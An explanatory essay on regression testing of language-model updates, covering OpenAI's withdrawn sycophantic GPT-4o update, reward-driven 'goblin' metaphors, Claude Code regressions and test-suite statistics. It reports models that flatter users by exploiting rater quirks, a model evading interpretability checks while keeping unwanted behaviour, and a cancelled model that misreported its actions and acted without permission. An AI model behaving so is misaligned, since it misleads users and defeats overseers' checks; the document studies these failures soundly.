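Goodfire acknowledges that its plan is limited by how well it can interpret models. The simplest version, deleting the pirate direction from each update, fails because the model learns to express the same style another way. Goodfire reports that gentler methods have worked in its experiments so far. Using interpretability tools in training also makes them less reliable as an independent test, since a model may learn to pass the tool's checks while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but accepts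 that tools built on the same assumptions may miss the same problems.

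## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025, and what regression tests can show

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues people's approval, for example by exploiting quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of giving better answers.

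Zavattari and colleagues' overseer had the right response for every scenario, but OpenAI had no comparable set of right responses for the conversations of its 500 million weekly users. The update did well on nearly all of the company's usual checks.

### How the update got through

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, explained that the company had wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective, and had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted three days later, gave a longer and more complicated explanation.

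OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Staff test many small adjustments to the training separately and then combine them into one new model. The adjustments combined in the April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

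Each change had looked beneficial on its own, as had each of the seven changes that together disrupted the detector of faked medical images. The combined model also generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and usefulness. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

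OpenAI has its own experts talk to each new model before release. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy in this update, but some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few people's concerns against good test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy.

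The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up votes, and the test measured those votes along with thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, a more agreeable model gets both a higher reward in training and a higher score in the test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Its responses flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, OpenAI started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

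### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what the test results were and when it reversed the release, but it was much less sure what had made the model sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

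Neither post gives a figure for how sycophantic the model became, or describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without one of the changes. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether the new reward signal alone would have caused the problem. The incident is strong evidence that a bad update can pass a large company's tests, but it provides little evidence about how this update went wrong.

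A year later, OpenAI investigated a sillier habit more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to use goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, but no test failed. The cause became clearer when staff divided the responses by the personality that users had selected. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

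Staff then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but it also affected answers given without them, where mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion during training.

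### New rules for releases

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect and the A/B test looks good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. The company also started adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

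In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model before its release, this time deciding that the regressions outweighed the improvement. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but had got worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

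It is harder to say whether ChatGPT has become less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article in a Hungarian computer magazine, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* contrasts users' complaints that the flattery is as bad as ever with a reviewer's five informal tests, whose results didn't match those complaints. But five tests are too few to settle the question, because even if a chatbot passed five randomly chosen tests, it could still be failing 45% of the time.

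### How much a clean result proves

That figure comes from a calculation. If an update breaks a share *p* of all requests, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the damage is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the regression rate, at 95% confidence, when every test passes. For more than about 30 tests, this limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Random tests, none showing a regression | Highest plausible rate of regressions | Cases in 100 million requests |
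|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26 million |
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

An update that passes all 1,000 tests could therefore still cause 300,000 regressions in 100 million requests. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and drawn at random from real user requests. Ten rewordings of each of 100 questions give less information than 1,000 unrelated questions. If only ten of the 1,000 tests are about medicine and none shows a regression, a regression rate of up to 26% on medical questions is still plausible.

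### Comparing the old version with the new one

Many companies build products on a language model that another company runs and can change without telling them. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) gave an early account of how such changes affect those products. They used five GPT-3.5 models from 2022 and 2023, with four prompts, to label online comments as toxic or not, and treated every pair of models as a possible update.

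Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Of the individual labels, 10.9% went from right to wrong. When an update raised overall accuracy, it still turned at least one right answer wrong 87.9% of the time. An update could also raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. In one case, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also contained two examples. A company that had picked the best prompt for the old model might need a different one for the new model, so Ma and colleagues recommend recording which prompt was used with which version.

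In ordinary software, one failed test usually means there is a bug to fix. Ma and colleagues argue that this rule is unworkable for language models because too many individual answers change. But average accuracy can hide serious damage. In one of their datasets, only 41 of 1,000 comments were toxic. A model that called every comment harmless would miss all 41 but still score 95.9%, which is higher than any of their models scored with any prompt.

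They therefore recommend testing by subgroup, with a limit on how far accuracy may fall in each. In their other dataset, of discussions among programmers, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the regressions. Results are less reliable for smaller subgroups. For example, severe toxicity seemed overrepresented among the regressions, but the dataset had only 74 toxic discussions in all.

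The engineer gets more information from each test by running both versions on the same prompts. Prompts that both versions get right, or both get wrong, tell her nothing about which is better, so she can set them aside and count the fixes *f* and the regressions *r*. McNemar's test then computes

(*f* − *r*)² ÷ (*f* + *r*).

McNemar's test squares the difference between the number of fixes and the number of regressions, then divides by their total. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose an update fixes 60 answers in a suite of 1,000 prompts and breaks 40. The result is 20² ÷ 100 = 4, so the gain is just statistically significant by this test, although an exact calculation gives a probability of 5.7%, slightly above the 5% threshold. If accuracy was about 80%, testing each version on different prompts would have required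 about three times as many prompts per version to measure the gain as precisely.

McNemar's test shows whether fixes outnumber regressions, but not whether the number of regressions is acceptable, as these three updates with the same net gain illustrate.

| Fixes | Regressions | Net gain | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 510 | 490 | 20 | 0.4 |

In the second row, 40 answers broke even though the update passed the test. If the suite represents real use, the same rate would cause 4 million regressions in 100 million requests. The engineer therefore needs a separate limit on the negative flip rate, and probably a stricter one for the subgroups where mistakes do the most harm.

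### When the answers vary

Some apparent regressions are due only to chance, because a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run. If both versions answer each of 1,000 prompts correctly nine times in ten, an engineer who runs each version once on each prompt will see about 90 regressions and 90 fixes.

She can deal with this by running each prompt several times on both versions and comparing how often the answers are right. If a prompt goes from 20 right answers out of 20 to 14 out of 20, chance is an unlikely explanation. If both versions were equally accurate on that prompt, six wrong answers among 40 would all come from the new version only about 1% of the time. A large suite will still contain a few drops like this by chance, so she should rerun the prompts that got worse.

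Ma and colleagues estimated the models' confidence by running each input 20 times at a setting that allows varied answers. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer every time, so checking only the inputs whose answers vary would miss most regressions.

Repeated runs also reveal differences that single-try accuracy hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 groups, each with four versions of the same kind of task. The researchers ran every prompt six times to estimate how often a model would be right every time.

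| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times out of four on one prompt | Right four times out of four on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were each right at least 95.6% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure (the last column), which requires 16 right answers in a row. Some drop is inevitable under that requirement. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have passed only 70% of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half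 from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

A suite with one version of each question could easily miss these failures. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three versions accounted for 11 in total.

The failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Comparing single tries with repeated ones is still useful for testing an update. When Gemini 4 Carbon did less reasoning before answering, its single-try accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.9%, but its score on the strictest measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Someone who uses the model for the same kind of task every day would be more likely to notice the second change.

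This may help explain a mistake Anthropic made in March 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

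### How a test suite wears out

A regression suite becomes less informative each time a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 revisions of a model, none of them really better or worse than the original. Each revision changes 100 answers in a suite of 1,000, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a regression. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 19 answers on average, and the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement by McNemar's test is more than 40%.

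The same thing happens when the team revises a model until no regressions remain. The prompts are no longer a random sample of what could go wrong, because the team has selected or trained a version that passes them. In the extreme case, a lookup table of the right answers would pass the suite. The 0.3% limit for 1,000 clean tests therefore no longer applies.

A fixed suite is still useful for checking that old errors haven't come back. For the final decision, the team can test on a fresh sample of prompts that is used only once, or on a private set that nobody uses during development. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 prompts.

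A test suite can also be too narrow or too small from the start. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. A small suite can easily miss a drop of this size. If an update changes a tenth of the answers, a team needs about 870 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3 percentage points.

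### Staged release and rollback

Some regressions are so rare that a company will probably find them only in real use. If an update causes a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests, a test suite of 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of producing one. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and the company gives the update to 1% of its users, about ten harmful answers will occur on the first day. The company can then stop the release before the other 99% of users get it.

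For this to work, someone has to recognise those ten cases among a million ordinary ones. OpenAI tested the sycophantic model on real users in an A/B test, but it counted signs of approval. It then released the model to everyone in about a day, which left little time for complaints to arrive.

Complaints can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code after lowering the default reasoning and before adding the length instruction. The bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated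 experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic took over a week to find its cause.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of tests for each model on every system prompt change, and to have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets. Changes that might make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

If a release goes wrong, the company can return to the old version, as long as it has kept the old weights and the software around them. Unlike subtracting one edit from a heavily edited model, this restores the earlier behaviour even if nobody knows what caused the problem. But it also brings back every error the update had fixed. OpenAI lost the intended improvements along with the sycophancy, and the rollback couldn't undo any harm the bad advice had caused.

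A company can't roll back behaviour that has already spread into other models. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, and it found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to use the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, to tell the model not to mention goblins.

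### Whether regression testing is possible

Engineers can measure regressions in neural networks, contrary to Boiten's objection that regression testing is impossible for such systems. With enough random tests, they can put an upper limit on how often an update breaks requests like the ones they tested, in respects that they know how to check, and they can tighten that limit by running more tests. The limit doesn't cover unusual requests missing from the sample, an attacker searching for a weakness, or a quality that nobody measured.

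The GPT-4o incident supports the objection in one respect, because OpenAI learned from its users how serious the problem was. But sycophancy was foreseeable. OpenAI knew about the risk, had written a rule against it, and could have tested for it, for example with test conversations in which the user defends a mistaken belief. The incident therefore casts more doubt on OpenAI's choice of tests than on testing itself.

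Chip designers find such gaps through coverage-driven verification. A chip has too many possible inputs to try them all, and correcting a mistake after manufacture is expensive. Engineers therefore list the conditions that might matter, such as the type of instruction and the state of the memory, and divide the combinations into buckets. A program generates random tests, a checker verifies each result, and the engineers track how many tests fall in each bucket. They then aim further tests at the empty buckets. When a test fails, they can add the condition that caused the failure to the list, which leads to many new tests instead of one. Engineers test self-driving cars in a similar way, using conditions such as the manoeuvre, the traffic and the weather.

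For a chatbot, the list might include six kinds of request, five emotional states, three lengths of conversation, whether memory is on, and whether the user is right, partly right or wrong. That makes 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 540 buckets. If 300 tests in a bucket all pass, the failure rate there is plausibly no higher than about 1%, so covering every bucket this way would take 162,000 test conversations. A company with 500 million weekly users could probably afford that.

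If OpenAI had built such a list from its Model Spec, the row for sycophancy would have been empty in April 2025. When testers felt that something was off, the company would have known that their concern matched a gap in its evidence, and would have found it harder to overrule them.

The method is less powerful for chatbots than for chips. A chip designer usually has a specification, and often a simpler simulation that gives the right output for any test. To check a chatbot for flattery, a company needs people or another model to judge the conversations, and these judges may also rate flattery highly. The buckets also contain only conditions that somebody thought of, which would not have included goblins.

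Comparing versions can catch some of these surprises. A program could count every word in the old and new models' answers to the same prompts and list the words whose frequency changed most. "Goblin" would probably have been near the top after GPT-5.1. Someone would still have had to decide that the change was an error.
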